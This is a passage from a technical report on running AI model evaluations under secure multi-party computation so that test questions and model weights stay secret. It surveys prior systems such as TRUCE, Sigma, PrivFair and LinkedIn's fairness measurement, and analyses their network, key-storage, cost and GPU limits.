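Researchers have used MPC to evaluate a chest X-ray classifier, a few small models in fairness audits, and language models with up to 13 billion parameters. No published MPC evaluation appears to have covered a leading commercial language model.

Most of the systems described so far are designed for private inference, which lets a customer get answers without showing a company the prompt. Evaluation uses nearly the same cryptography, but the protocol also has to mark the answers and combine them into a score, and the developer has a reason to want a high score.

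### A test the seller can't prepare for

*Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) begins with the seller's incentive to cheat. Its main example is Volkswagen, which built diesel engines that ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. The engineers could do this because they knew the test conditions and could design for them.

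AI products are easy to rig in the same way. Buchsbaum and colleagues show that for any finite test, a model could store the right answers and get everything else wrong. A good score therefore means little if the seller could have built the model around the test.

Buchsbaum and colleagues proposed running a buyer's test under MPC, so that the buyer can reuse the same secret test at any time. Otherwise, the buyer would have to write a new test for every product, which is expensive, or hold tests on a few fixed dates, which would make sellers wait. MPC also hides the model from the buyer, who might otherwise inspect it and pick questions that it fails in order to push down the price.

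Scores still leak information, because a seller could submit many slightly different models and work out from their scores which changes helped. To prevent this, Buchsbaum and colleagues add random noise to each model's total and announce only whether it passed. They prove that the number of models they can then test with *n* items grows almost as fast as *n*².

The proof requires very large tests, however. To be 90% sure that every model more than 10 percentage points above or below the pass mark gets the right verdict, the buyer would need about six million items under the proof's formulas. This guarantee covers the worst case, and a smaller test might work well in practice, but an institute with 322 questions couldn't rely on the guarantee.

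Buchsbaum and colleagues tested the cryptography on a related problem, in which a lender's secret model predicted the return on a loan from a customer's private financial details. Three Amazon cloud servers ran the model, a set of 32 small decision trees, under a protocol that stays secure if one server is malicious. The run took 15.4 seconds and used about 125 MB of traffic per server. The experiment included neither a secret test nor the noise mechanism, so it showed only that MPC could run a small model quickly.

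### Chest X-rays

A real evaluation in medicine followed a few years later. Microsoft's *EzPC* describes a software framework that turns ordinary model code into an MPC protocol, and a project that used the framework to test a seven-million-parameter model from Stanford University that detected lung diseases in chest X-rays. CARING, a medical imaging research centre, supplied 500 labelled patient images. Stanford wanted to protect its model, and CARING could not freely share its patients' data.

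Two standard cloud machines took 15 minutes per image, about 3,000 times as long as without MPC. The whole test took five days and cost less than $100. The images don't depend on each other, so with enough machines the team could have processed them all at once in 15 minutes.

The protocol doesn't seem to have changed the results. The researchers also ran the model with and without MPC on 1,149 images from seven sites in the United States and India, and found no significant difference in how well it detected any of the diseases.

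Five days is quick for an evaluation. According to Microsoft, the legal agreements that hospitals and AI companies otherwise need often take several months. Five days would be far too slow, however, for a doctor waiting for a diagnosis.

### What it costs to trust nobody

Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues (2022) measured how much the running time of *PrivFair*, their software library for fairness audits, depends on whom the parties are willing to trust. A company has a secret model, and an investigator has test cases that include sensitive facts such as each person's gender. Both split their inputs into secret shares, and two or three servers use the shares to compute how the model treats each group. With two servers, the company and the investigator can run one each.

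The servers first run the model on every test case. They then hold three secret bits for each case *i* and each possible label: gᵢ is 1 if the label is correct, pᵢ is 1 if the model chose it, and aᵢ is 1 if the person belongs to the protected group. The number of false positives in that group, for example, is the sum of

(1 − gᵢ) × pᵢ × aᵢ

over all cases. The servers compute the other counts in the same way and divide them to get error rates for each group. Only the investigator learns these rates.

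Pentyala and colleagues tested a credit-scoring model with 47 parameters on 200 people, and an emotion-recognition model with 1.48 million parameters on 56 images. The times below are for one fairness measure and include the offline phase.

| Servers and adversary | Credit model | Emotion model |
|---|---|---|
| Three servers, semi-honest | 1.4 s | 30 s |
| Three servers, malicious | 6.4 s | 199 s |
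| Two servers, semi-honest | 3.3 s | 5,866 s |
| Two servers, malicious | 239 s | 42,745 s |

Auditing the emotion model on 56 images took 30 seconds with three semi-honest servers, no two of which colluded. Protecting against malicious servers made the audit about seven times slower, and removing the third server made it about 200 times slower. An investigator who trusted nobody needed both changes and had to wait almost 12 hours for the results.

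Pentyala and colleagues argue that audits are rarely urgent and should therefore use the strictest settings, which is reasonable for small models. But they also expect the running time to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. A model with seven billion parameters has more than 4,700 times as many as the emotion model, so at that rate 56 inputs would take over six years. This estimate is crude, because the two kinds of model work differently and newer protocols are faster, but it helps explain why evaluations of language models have relied on weaker assumptions.

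### Language models in TRUCE

The most direct evidence on language models comes from TRUCE, the private benchmarking project at Microsoft Research India. Its software offers five ways to run a secret test: through the developer's API, on the test owner's machine if the model is open, on a trusted third party's machine, in an enclave, or under MPC. The developer requests an evaluation, the test owner has to agree, and the software publishes the result on a leaderboard. Rajore and colleagues also suggest using commitments to let an auditor check the quality of a secret test.

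They compared the last three options on four public models. Each machine had an Nvidia H100 graphics chip, and the MPC runs used two machines, one for each party, connected at 24 gigabits per second. BERT-Base classified sentences as positive or negative, the Hindi language model Airavata judged whether one sentence follows from another, Llama2-7B predicted the last word of a passage, and VGG16 classified photographs. The slowdown in the table compares MPC with a trusted third party, and the traffic per item is the total MPC traffic divided by the number of test items.

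| Model | Test items | Third party | Enclave | MPC | Slowdown | MPC traffic per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,821 | 0.0014 s | 0.0016 s | 1.32 s | 965× | 0.79 GB |
| Airavata | 5,010 | 0.0083 s | 0.0085 s | 12.16 s | 1,461× | 15.1 GB |
| Llama2-7B | 5,153 | 0.0530 s | 0.0535 s | 12.27 s | 232× | 38.6 GB |
| VGG16 | 10,000 | 0.0006 s | 0.0006 s | 0.33 s | 598× | 0.32 GB |

At these speeds, Llama2-7B would finish its test in about four and a half minutes on a third party's machine and only a few seconds later in an enclave. Under MPC, it would take 17.6 hours and about 199,000 GB of network traffic. The enclave needs only 25.5 GB of traffic because the parties exchange nothing after sending it the weights and the test. Rajore and colleagues call the overhead of MPC "tractable", and an evaluator could probably accept 17.6 hours for a test of this kind.

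The slowdown is a less useful number than the 12 seconds. Airavata and Llama2-7B take almost the same time under MPC, but the slowdown is 1,461 times for Airavata and 232 times for Llama2-7B, because Airavata was six times as fast in the ordinary runs. The two models are about the same size, so the ordinary runs probably differed in some way that Rajore and colleagues don't describe.

The traffic is also hard to interpret. Llama2-7B sent two and a half times as much data per item as Airavata in about the same time, possibly because the times and the traffic are for different inputs. For the language models, Rajore and colleagues averaged the times for ten samples of 100 tokens each, but the traffic covers the whole test sets, whose item lengths they don't give. At 24 gigabits per second, sending 38.6 GB in one direction would take almost 13 seconds, longer than the reported time for the whole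 computation. Either the total counts traffic in both directions, or the average test item needed more data than the timed samples. The results therefore don't show how much traffic each token causes or how the time grows with input length.

They also don't cover long answers, which take many forward passes. Each of the three language tasks requires only a label or a word.

### What the 12 seconds leave out

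The protocol behind these numbers is Sigma, an FSS system that Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues introduced in *Sigma* (2024). Rajore and colleagues don't say whether their times include generating the FSS keys, but the times probably exclude it. Gupta and colleagues leave key generation out of their main results, in which Llama2-7B took 23 seconds for 128 tokens on older graphics chips and a slower network. The 12 seconds in TRUCE look like the same measurement on better hardware.

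The omitted key generation takes substantial time. Gupta and colleagues compared Sigma with CrypTen on five smaller models. Sigma was 12 to 19 times as fast as CrypTen without key generation, but only 1.1 to 4.1 times as fast as CrypTen's online phase with it. Key generation made Sigma at least three times slower on every model, and at least 11 times slower on one of them. If the smaller factor also applied to Llama2-7B, each item in TRUCE would take more than 36 seconds and the whole test more than two days. An evaluator could generate the keys in advance, but would still need somewhere to store them.

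The keys also affect whom the parties have to trust. Gupta and colleagues tested Sigma with a trusted dealer making the keys, and both parties had to be semi-honest. Rajore and colleagues, by contrast, write that MPC lets the parties compute without trusting each other or anyone else. Neither project measured how long making the keys would take without a dealer.

Rajore and colleagues report no test scores, but Gupta and colleagues checked Sigma's accuracy on 13 combinations of model and test. Under Sigma, Llama2-7B correctly predicted the last word of 69.92% of the same 5,153 passages, compared with 70.17% in an ordinary run. Llama2-13B scored 72.99% under Sigma and 73.14% without it. Most of the other differences were below one percentage point. The largest was on a test with 408 items, where BERT-Base scored 87.25% under Sigma and 84.31% without it. This unexplained gain of 12 items should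 worry an evaluator as much as a loss would.

TRUCE appears to be the only published comparison of MPC with an enclave for evaluating language models. More recent work on secret tests has mostly used enclaves. The system in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) runs in one. Beers and Toner describe a trial by OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic that also used an enclave, with the small public model GPT-2.

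### Computing only the score

Evaluation under MPC is much faster if the developer runs the model normally and the protocol handles only the scoring. The slowest PrivFair audit took 42,745 seconds (about 12 hours). Running the emotion model under MPC took 42,516 of those seconds, and the fairness calculation took the other 229 (about four minutes).

The developer then has to see the test inputs, so this method doesn't work for an institute with secret biology questions. It suits evaluations in which the inputs are harmless but other information is sensitive. That information has usually been the race or ethnicity of the people a model makes decisions about.

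xD, a team at the US Census Bureau, built a demonstration for this case, which it describes in *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025). Suppose an agency has built a model but doesn't know its users' ethnicity, while the Census Bureau does. The agency runs the model and writes down a 1 for each person about whom it was right and a 0 for everyone else. The two sides then use Private Join and Compute, an open-source protocol from Google. It tells both of them how many people appear in the agency's data and on the Bureau's list for one ethnic group, and it tells the agency the sum of the 1s and 0s for those people. If 400 people match and the sum is 340, the model was right for 85% of them. Repeating this for every group shows whether the model works worse for some than for others.

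The demonstration used only public data, with one side running on a government cloud service and the other on a developer's own computer (xD, *Privacy-preserving model auditing demo*, 2025). A real service would need a minimum group size, because if an agency submitted data on a single person, the number of matches would reveal whether that person was on the list. xD hoped that the Census Bureau would eventually offer such measurements to trusted partners. *Measuring Demographic Disparities with Groupwise Private Set Intersection* (Lazovich, 2024) mentions outside audits of machine learning models as a use that came up in interviews with potential users.

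Meta's *Responsible AI* describes a project the company began in 2022 to measure whether people of different races have different experiences on Instagram. Users could state their race in a voluntary survey run by the polling company YouGov. YouGov split the responses among three universities and a technology company, Oasis Labs, and Instagram received only aggregated results. Oasis Labs' *Privacy-Preserving AI* describes a system it built with Meta that combines such data with the predictions of AI models. Only the organisation that owns the models learns the measurements, so the system protects users but doesn't make the company accountable to anyone outside.

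The clearest recent example is LinkedIn, which has used a two-party protocol to check two of its AI ranking systems for racial bias, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity. For the rest, it estimates the probability of each of six categories from surname and location. One team holds this information, and the team that runs the ranking system holds its scores and outcomes.

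1. Each team encrypts its list of member IDs, and the other team encrypts the result again with its own key. The order of the two encryptions doesn't matter, so a member on both lists gets the same code, and the teams can match their records without seeing each other's IDs.
2. The product team encrypts its values with a form of HE that allows addition. The other team multiplies each encrypted value by the probability that the member belongs to a certain group, and adds up the products.
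3. The product team decrypts only the totals, which give the average result for each group.

LinkedIn also adds random errors to members' own answers beforehand, so nobody can identify them by comparing the results of repeated measurements. Osoba and colleagues present the system as proof that such measurements are feasible at industrial scale. But both parties are teams in the same company, so their work doesn't show that two organisations with conflicting interests could use the system.

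European law may increase demand for MPC, because the EU AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk employment systems for fairness after release. Baranowska, Eguíluz Castañeira and colleagues (2026) examine MPC as a way to do this without revealing sensitive attributes. Jahangirirad, Kyi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 833 people in Europe about which MPC designs they would accept.

All these fairness measurements depend on the model's outputs being genuine. In xD's scheme, an agency could write a 1 where its model was wrong, and the protocol would count it as a correct answer. LinkedIn has little reason to falsify outputs when it is testing itself, but a company under investigation might have one. Running the whole model under MPC makes such cheating harder. A developer could still enter a different model, but it couldn't change individual answers to improve the score, because it would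 see neither the questions nor the answers.

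## What limits the speed: network delay, traffic or computation?

The same protocol can run the same model in five seconds on one network and three minutes on another. The parties have to wait for each other hundreds or thousands of times and exchange gigabytes of data, so the connection between them matters at least as much as their chips. A simple formula approximates the total time:

T ≈ C + R × τ + S / W.

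Here C is the time the machines spend computing, and R is the number of rounds. The round-trip time, τ, is the time it takes for a message to reach the other party and a reply to come back. S is the amount of data the parties send, and W is the bandwidth, or how much data the connection carries per second. In *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026) used a version of this formula to design a system that won a competition for fast private drug screening.

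Faster chips reduce C, and a better connection raises W. No similar upgrade reduces τ over long distances, because light takes about a millisecond to travel 200 kilometres through optical fibre. The only ways to reduce the time lost to delay are to use fewer rounds or move the machines closer together.

### When each cost dominates

Fenaux, Xie and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of network delay and traffic in *Private Vertical Federated Inference for Time-Series*. They ran the last part of a fraud-detection model under MPC in four sizes. The larger versions had wider layers but the same number of them, so all four needed 32 rounds. The network had a 40-millisecond round-trip time and a bandwidth of 100 megabits per second, and each batch contained 64 items.

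| Traffic per batch | Communication time |
|---|---|
| 6 MB | 2.6 s |
| 30 MB | 2.6 s |
| 181 MB | 14.3 s |
| 1,732 MB | 138.4 s |

Increasing the traffic from 6 to 30 MB didn't change the running time, because the parties spent nearly all of the 2.6 seconds waiting for messages to arrive. At 1,732 MB, transferring the data accounts for the whole time. The 2.6 seconds average 81 milliseconds per round, or about two round trips, so a round can take longer than the formula suggests. It can also take less time if both parties send at the same moment.

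The formula also works on real networks. Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Inference*, used CrypTen to run two image classifiers on three small machines rented from Amazon. They first put the machines in one data centre zone in Stockholm, then spread them over several zones nearby. The bandwidth stayed the same, but the round-trip time rose from 0.20 to 1.16 milliseconds. The running time of LeNet, the smaller classifier, rose from 0.31 to 0.59 seconds, which implies about 290 round trips. With machines in Seoul and Stockholm, where a round trip takes about 250 milliseconds, 290 round trips should take about 73 seconds, and LeNet took 72.7 seconds.

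The same calculation for the larger classifier, ResNet-18, gives about 990 round trips and predicts a time of 253 seconds between Seoul and Stockholm, but the actual run took 310 seconds. Traffic probably explains the extra 57 seconds, since this connection carried only about 120 megabits per second, compared with 4.9 gigabits per second within Stockholm.

Computation becomes the main limit when the network is very fast, and it still takes considerable time. Seo and colleagues also ran CrypTen with a single party on a laptop, which involved no network communication. Small models still took roughly 50 to 200 times as long as in an ordinary run.

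### One model on five networks

The best controlled evidence comes from *Beyond Latency* (Huang et al.), which compared three methods on the same hardware. Earlier studies had tested them on different machines and networks. The first method, which CrypTen uses, converts arithmetic shares to binary shares to compare values ("share conversion" below). The other two are function secret sharing (FSS) and homomorphic encryption (HE).

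They tested two text models, BERT-Tiny and BERT-Base, and two image models, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50. The smallest has 0.27 million parameters and the largest, BERT-Base, has 110 million. Each party had an Nvidia A6000 graphics chip. They ran share conversion with an optimised version of CrypTen, and FSS on the text models with Sigma, the system behind the MPC results in TRUCE.

Huang and colleagues partly emulated the five networks. They ran both parties on one computer and calculated the communication time from the number of rounds and the size of the messages. The results therefore leave out congestion and other problems of real connections, but they make it easy to see the effect of each change to the network. The table gives the time for BERT-Base to process one input of 128 tokens. "Total" includes the offline phase.

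| Round trip | Bandwidth | Share conversion, online | Share conversion, total | FSS, online | FSS, total | HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 ms | 50 GB/s | 5.2 s | 5.3 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s | 149 s |
| 0.02 ms | 1 GB/s | 8.2 s | 9.1 s | 2.3 s | 24 s | 149 s |
| 70 ms | 50 GB/s | 182 s | 183 s | 33 s | 38 s | 149 s |
| 70 ms | 1 GB/s | 186 s | 187 s | 34 s | 55 s | 149 s |
| 70 ms | 70 MB/s | 232 s | 243 s | 47 s | 301 s | 149 s |

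The HE time is the same on every network because HE needs so little communication. This time is an estimate because the largest layer of BERT-Base did not fit in the chip's memory.

FSS has the fastest online phase on all five networks. When the offline phase is included, FSS is the slowest of the three methods on the last network, and HE is the fastest.

### How many round trips, and how much data?

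One can infer from these times how often the parties wait and how much they send. At 50 GB/s, raising the round-trip time from 0.02 to 70 milliseconds adds about 177 seconds to the online phase of share conversion, or about 2,500 consecutive round trips. The same change adds about 32 seconds to FSS, or about 450 round trips. The times at 1 GB/s give almost identical numbers.

BERT-Base has 12 layers, so share conversion needs about 210 round trips per layer, partly because of softmax. According to *MPCFormer* (2022), each comparison in CrypTen takes seven rounds, and finding the largest of 128 attention scores takes seven stages of comparisons. That comes to about 50 rounds per layer, or 600 for the whole model, before the parties compute any exponentials, divisions or square roots. Huang and colleagues put finding the maximum at less than 20% of the resources needed for a single input, so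 the optimised version of CrypTen seems to need somewhat fewer rounds.

The same method gives the traffic. With a round-trip time of 70 milliseconds, cutting the bandwidth from 50 GB/s to 70 MB/s raises the total time for FSS from 38 to 301 seconds. This implies that the parties and the dealer transfer about 18 GB for a single 128-token input. Only about 1 GB of this is in the online phase, and most of the other 17 GB is keys. Share conversion transfers about 4 GB in total.

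Published comparisons can hide this difference. The survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) gives 0.99 GB of traffic for FSS on BERT-Base and 281 GB for an early system based on additive shares. But 0.99 GB matches the online phase alone, so the FSS figure probably leaves out the keys.

Putting the inferred numbers into the formula shows how each method spends its time on the slowest network:

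| Method | Computation | Delay | Traffic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share conversion | 5 s | 177 s | 60 s | 243 s |
| FSS | 6 s | 32 s | 263 s | 301 s |
| HE | 149 s | almost none | almost none | 149 s |

A faster connection would therefore help FSS much more than share conversion, and would not help HE at all. Faster chips would help HE the most.

Studies also assume different delays for a wide-area network, which changes how long the parties wait. Ma and colleagues assume 4 milliseconds, which suits two sites in the same region. *LRD-MPC* (2026) uses 35 milliseconds, the average between northern and southern cities in the United States, and a bandwidth of 5 gigabits (about 0.6 GB) per second. For 2,500 round trips, the parties wait 10 seconds if each takes 4 milliseconds, but more than ten minutes if each takes 250 milliseconds, as between Seoul and Stockholm.

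### Running many questions at once

Batching avoids most of the waiting. The parties take many inputs through the model together, and in each round they send one large message that covers all of them. Knott and colleagues point out that the number of rounds doesn't depend on how many inputs there are. For a batch of B inputs, the time per input is roughly

C + (R × τ) / B + S / W,

where C and S are now the computation and traffic for one input. With 128 inputs, each one bears only 1/128 of the delay. The last term doesn't shrink, because every input still needs its own masked numbers and, with FSS, its own keys.

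Huang and colleagues found that, with a round-trip time of 70 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 50 GB/s, batches of 128 let share conversion process 51 times as many BERT-Base inputs per second. The online phase of FSS, which has fewer rounds to save, processed 25 times as many. With the offline phase included, FSS processed about six times as many. The next table converts their results for batches of 128 into inputs per hour.

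| Round trip | Bandwidth | Share conversion, total | FSS, keys ready | FSS, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 ms | 50 GB/s | 1,600 | 3,300 | 650 |
| 0.02 ms | 1 GB/s | 610 | 1,800 | 140 |
| 70 ms | 50 GB/s | 1,000 | 2,700 | 610 |
| 70 ms | 1 GB/s | 500 | 1,600 | 150 |
| 70 ms | 70 MB/s | 60 | 250 | 11 |

Homomorphic encryption (HE) processes about 25 inputs per hour, regardless of network speed. Huang and colleagues ran it one input at a time because a single input fills most of the chip's memory.

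Distance matters much less in this table than in the one for single inputs. At 50 GB/s, the longer round trip made share conversion 35 times slower for a single input, but it reduces the batched rate only from 1,600 to 1,000 per hour. Bandwidth matters much more. At 70 MB/s, batching makes share conversion only about four times faster, reaching roughly one input per minute, because sending 4 GB takes about a minute. Batching does not speed up FSS with keys included at this bandwidth.

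Share conversion also beats FSS on every network when key delivery is counted. This result is less favourable to FSS than the one Gupta and colleagues reported when they introduced Sigma. The optimised version of CrypTen probably explains part of the difference, and counting key delivery may explain more.

Pentyala and colleagues observed the same floor in their drug-screening system, which they ran on two graphics chips exchanging real messages at 1 gigabit per second. Increasing the batch size from 16 to 1,024 cut the computation per prediction from 56.9 to 0.9 milliseconds. Communication stayed at about 8.6 milliseconds for batches of 64 or more, almost all of it spent sending about half a megabyte from each server, so a faster chip would hardly have helped with batches of 1,024.

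The system is fast partly because only the drug is secret, while the model's weights and the target protein are public. If all three were secret, each server would send 41.5 MB per prediction, about 80 times as much. AI evaluation is closer to this harder case because both the weights and the questions are secret.

Batching suits evaluation better than chat because an institute has all its questions ready at the start, no answer depends on another, and nobody is waiting for a reply. Suppose a test has 322 short questions, as the Virology Capabilities Test does, and the model is the size of BERT-Base. With a round-trip time of 70 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 1 GB/s, share conversion would need almost 17 hours to process the questions one at a time, but only about 40 minutes in batches of 128. Each batch would take about 15 minutes, which is acceptable for an evaluation but too slow for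 chat.

Memory limits batch size, especially for long inputs. Fenaux and colleagues also tried to run a complete small transformer under MPC on sequences of up to 1,534 steps. Only one sequence at a time fit on a chip with 80 GB of memory, and it took almost four hours on a local network. Huang and colleagues tested BERT-Base on inputs of up to 512 tokens and found that share conversion slowed down more than FSS as the inputs grew, because it needs more rounds and traffic to find the largest attention score.

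### Keys, storage and cost

FSS is fast only until the parties run out of unused keys and have to wait for the dealer. In one test by Huang and colleagues, ResNet-20 processed about six images per second at 70 MB/s while keys were available and 0.4 per second once they ran out. They also simulated a service that received 200 jobs of 128 images each, one every ten seconds on average. The jobs needed about 3.8 TB of keys in total. With too little storage for keys, some jobs waited more than five minutes.

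Generating the keys can take less time than sending them. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Sigma needed 48.8 GB of keys for one 128-token input to BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT-Base. A modern graphics chip generated the keys in 3.2 seconds, but sending them at 70 MB/s would take almost 12 minutes. Ma and colleagues' own system reduced the keys to 37.1 GB, which is still about 16 times the online traffic.

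The drug-screening system has the opposite problem. Its dealer needed 78 seconds to prepare the material for 512 predictions, and the servers used it up in about five seconds. The competition timed only the online phase. If the servers had to screen drugs continuously, the dealer would limit their speed.

An evaluator can plan around this, because it knows in advance how many questions it will ask and how long they are. The keys don't depend on the questions or the weights, so the dealer could spend a week making them before the test starts, and could even send them on hard drives. However, anyone who copied the keys on the way could later unmask the values the parties exchange.

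For 322 inputs of 128 tokens, the keys would still take up about 5.5 TB for BERT-Base and almost 16 TB for BERT-large. Huang and colleagues calculated that reading keys from disk at 1 GB/s would cut the batched online speed of FSS for BERT-Base to 12% of normal. Disks that read 10 GB/s would remove nearly all of this slowdown. Share conversion needs less than 1 GB of main memory for the same model.

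Data transfer is the largest expense in MPC. Huang and colleagues used Amazon's prices of $0.02 per gigabyte on a fast dedicated connection and about $0.001 per second for a machine with one graphics chip. At those prices and the traffic inferred above, transferring the data for one BERT-Base input costs about 37 cents with FSS and 8 cents with share conversion. HE costs about 15 cents per input, nearly all of it for computation. The whole test of 322 questions would cost roughly $120 with FSS, $27 with share conversion and $48 with HE.

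These amounts are trivial for a government institute, but BERT-Base is tiny by current standards, and the bill grows with the traffic. A faster connection doesn't reduce the traffic, and the fastest one adds a fee of about $85 per hour.

HE uses the most energy in most of the settings, because it keeps a graphics chip busy for minutes. Share conversion uses the least, but Huang and colleagues estimated that for the two smallest models, up to nearly half of its energy goes to machines waiting for messages.

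### Why not put the machines side by side?

Researchers often test MPC on a local network because it removes nearly all of the delay and usually offers more bandwidth. The connection in the TRUCE tests, for example, had about five times the bandwidth that *LRD-MPC* assumes between distant cities.

MPC protects the secrets only if nobody can see both machines' shares. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, point out that if both machines are in the same cloud data centre, a malicious employee of the cloud company could read the memory of both. If a developer and an institute trusted the company not to do this, they could let it run the test without MPC. Huang and colleagues therefore treat long-distance networks as the main case and local networks as an optimistic one.

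Using different cloud companies or different regions avoids the problem but brings back the delay and the transfer charges. As a compromise, Liu and colleagues suggest that the parties put their machines in separate buildings on the same city block, with each party employing its own staff and guards. A 150-metre cable that carries 200 gigabits per second costs about $500, and the distance adds only about a microsecond of delay. Both buildings would still be subject to the same government, which matters if the parties come from different countries and don't trust each other's authorities.

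Few evaluators could afford to build a data centre next to a developer's. Large cloud companies could build neighbouring sites and rent them out, but Liu and colleagues knew of none that did. Colocation is already available: customers install their own servers in a shared building, and the operator supplies power and network cables. The operator doesn't control the software, but it has physical access to both parties' servers and could attach a device that records what passes between memory and processor.

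If both parties split their inputs into shares before sending them to the building, the operator would have to break into both servers to recover the weights and the questions. Liu and colleagues propose cages that erase a server's memory when opened, but leave the design to future work. Until such cages exist, each party could post a guard next to its own server.

Earlier studies found that local networks made some MPC systems up to ten times faster. Liu and colleagues connected two servers directly, multiplied a matrix by a vector under MPC, and found that existing software doesn't take full advantage of a local network. With garbled circuits, replacing a 10-gigabit network card with a 200-gigabit one made little difference, because the program couldn't produce data fast enough to fill even the slower connection. Rewriting the software for the faster card made garbled circuits about 4.5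 times faster and secret sharing about 10 times faster. They estimate, optimistically, that also using more processor cores could make MPC 1,000 times faster than it is over a long-distance network.

For a test with many short, independent questions, batching already provides much of the benefit of placing the servers close together. In the BERT-Base results at 50 GB/s, removing the 70-millisecond delay raised the rate of share conversion by only about 60%. An institute with such a test would do better to keep its server in its own building and pay for a faster connection. Proximity helps more when the steps must run in sequence and there are few questions to batch, as with a small number of long answers.

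## Can specialised hardware remove the limits?

Specialised hardware can compute much faster and move data more quickly, but it can't remove the limits entirely. In the formula T ≈ C + R × τ + S / W, faster chips reduce only the computing time C, and better connections raise only the bandwidth W. The number of rounds R and the traffic S depend on the protocol and the model, and distance sets a minimum for the round-trip time τ.

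Accelerators for MPC do not create a new trust problem, because each party runs its own chips, which handle only that party's shares and keys. Neither party has to trust hardware that the other controls.

### Secret shares on graphics chips

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are fast at multiplying matrices of floating-point numbers, which keep a number's leading digits and round off the rest. Rounding does little harm in an ordinary model, but it makes arithmetic on secret shares incorrect. The product of two 64-bit shares can have 128 bits, and the protocol needs the lowest 64, but a 64-bit floating-point number keeps only the highest 53. Pentyala and colleagues point out that PyTorch, a standard AI library, doesn't offer 64-bit integer matrix multiplication on Nvidia's GPUs.

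Their drug-screening system uses a workaround from an earlier system, CryptGPU, which splits each number into smaller pieces called limbs. It works like long multiplication by hand. With numbers that wrap at 256, for example, 200 is 12 × 16 + 8 and 63 is 3 × 16 + 15. Their product is

8 × 15 + 16 × (12 × 15 + 8 × 3) + 256 × (12 × 3).

The last term is a multiple of 256, so it wraps to 0. The rest adds up to 3,384, which wraps to 56, as does the full product, 200 × 63 = 12,600. For 64-bit numbers, the system uses four limbs of 16 bits each. Ten of the 16 products between limbs affect the result, and each is small enough for floating-point hardware to compute exactly.

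One matrix product on shares therefore takes ten ordinary ones. If the weights are secret too, each server in a two-party protocol does about three times as many multiplications, for a total of about 30.

GPUs still do this work much faster than ordinary processors. According to *LRD-MPC*, CryptGPU was up to eight times as fast as CPU systems. Piranha, a later system that does the integer arithmetic directly, was about four times as fast as CryptGPU. But matrix multiplication, including its communication, accounts for only 36 to 51% of the running time in *LRD-MPC*'s measurements, so a chip that did it instantly would at best halve the total.

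### Comparisons and one-time keys

Function secret sharing (FSS) suits GPUs in one respect, because it replaces most of the messages in a comparison with local computation. To evaluate a compressed key, though, each server walks down a 63-level tree and runs the AES encryption algorithm twice at each level. Each step depends on the one before, so a GPU can run many comparisons in parallel but can't split up a single one. The drug-screening model needs 12,624 comparisons for each drug, which takes each server about 1.6 million runs of AES.

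Starting a program on a GPU also takes several microseconds, however little work the program does. Pentyala and colleagues wrote the first version of their system with standard PyTorch operations. It started several small programs at every level of the tree, and each wrote its intermediate results to the GPU's slow main memory. They replaced the small programs with a single one that goes through all 63 levels and keeps its intermediate values in the chip's fastest memory. They arranged the keys in memory as in Orca (2024), an earlier GPU system for FSS.

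For a batch of 256 drugs, the new program made the computing 8.5 times faster, cutting it from 6.48 to 0.76 seconds. But the whole run became only 2.9 times faster, because communication took as long as before. According to Pentyala and colleagues, no GPU or batch size can get below the time needed to send each input's data.

The minimum time per prediction would be much higher if the protein and the weights were secret as well as the drug. The extra traffic would raise it to about two-thirds of a second, however fast the GPUs were, on the same connection with 1 gigabit per second shared between both directions. The computation would also grow, to about 435,000 comparisons.

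Memory is the other problem. A key takes up more than a kilobyte per comparison and has to be in GPU memory when the server uses it. The keys for 100,000 drugs take up more than a terabyte, while a GPU holds tens of gigabytes. Pentyala and colleagues load the keys for one batch at a time and then discard them. This solves the memory problem, but the dealer still has to generate and deliver every key.

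### Better software on new GPUs

Ma and colleagues tested how much software changes can improve performance on current hardware. Their system, FuseFSS, replaces the hand-written steps for functions such as softmax and GELU in the earlier FSS system Sigma. They ran both systems on two Nvidia Blackwell workstation GPUs, one for each party.

On five BERT and GPT models, FuseFSS was 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as Sigma. It also reduced online traffic by 9 to 16%, key size by 20 to 24%, and key generation time by 14 to 23%. For BERT-Base, nearly all of the time saved came from softmax, GELU and normalisation. Finding the largest attention score, which FuseFSS doesn't redesign, takes almost half of the remaining softmax time.

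These speed-ups come from a test with very little network delay. Ma and colleagues also calculated how long one 128-token input to BERT-Base would take on slower networks:

| Network | Sigma | FuseFSS | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test setup | 1.61 s | 1.15 s | 1.40× |
| 1 GB/s, 0.5 ms round trip | 3.99 s | 3.36 s | 1.19× |
| 400 MB/s, 4 ms round trip | 11.12 s | 9.94 s | 1.12× |

The advantage shrinks because both systems need almost the same number of rounds. The projected times imply about 1,100 rounds for each, more than twice the number of round trips inferred earlier from Huang and colleagues' results for Sigma. The two studies probably count exchanges differently. By Ma and colleagues' formula, FuseFSS would be only about 2% faster for a single input with a 70-millisecond round trip and a bandwidth of 1 GB/s. Batching would restore some of the advantage, because FuseFSS saves traffic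 and computation on every input.

Part of the GPU's work serves only to protect the secrets. Without padding, the number of comparisons in a compiled function could depend on the random mask, so anyone who saw that number would learn something about the mask and therefore about the hidden value. FuseFSS prevents this by padding every function to a fixed size. In a small test of one GELU step, the padding raised the running time from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

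The gains were smaller on larger models. On LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, with inputs of 16 to 64 tokens, FuseFSS was 1.05 to 1.22 times as fast as Sigma. A 64-token input to LLaMA-3.1-8B took 10.6 seconds and used up 160 GB of keys. The GPU could generate these keys in 6.6 seconds, but sending them at 1 GB/s would take 160 seconds. Unless the dealer had delivered the keys beforehand, a faster GPU would therefore save a few seconds out of almost three minutes.

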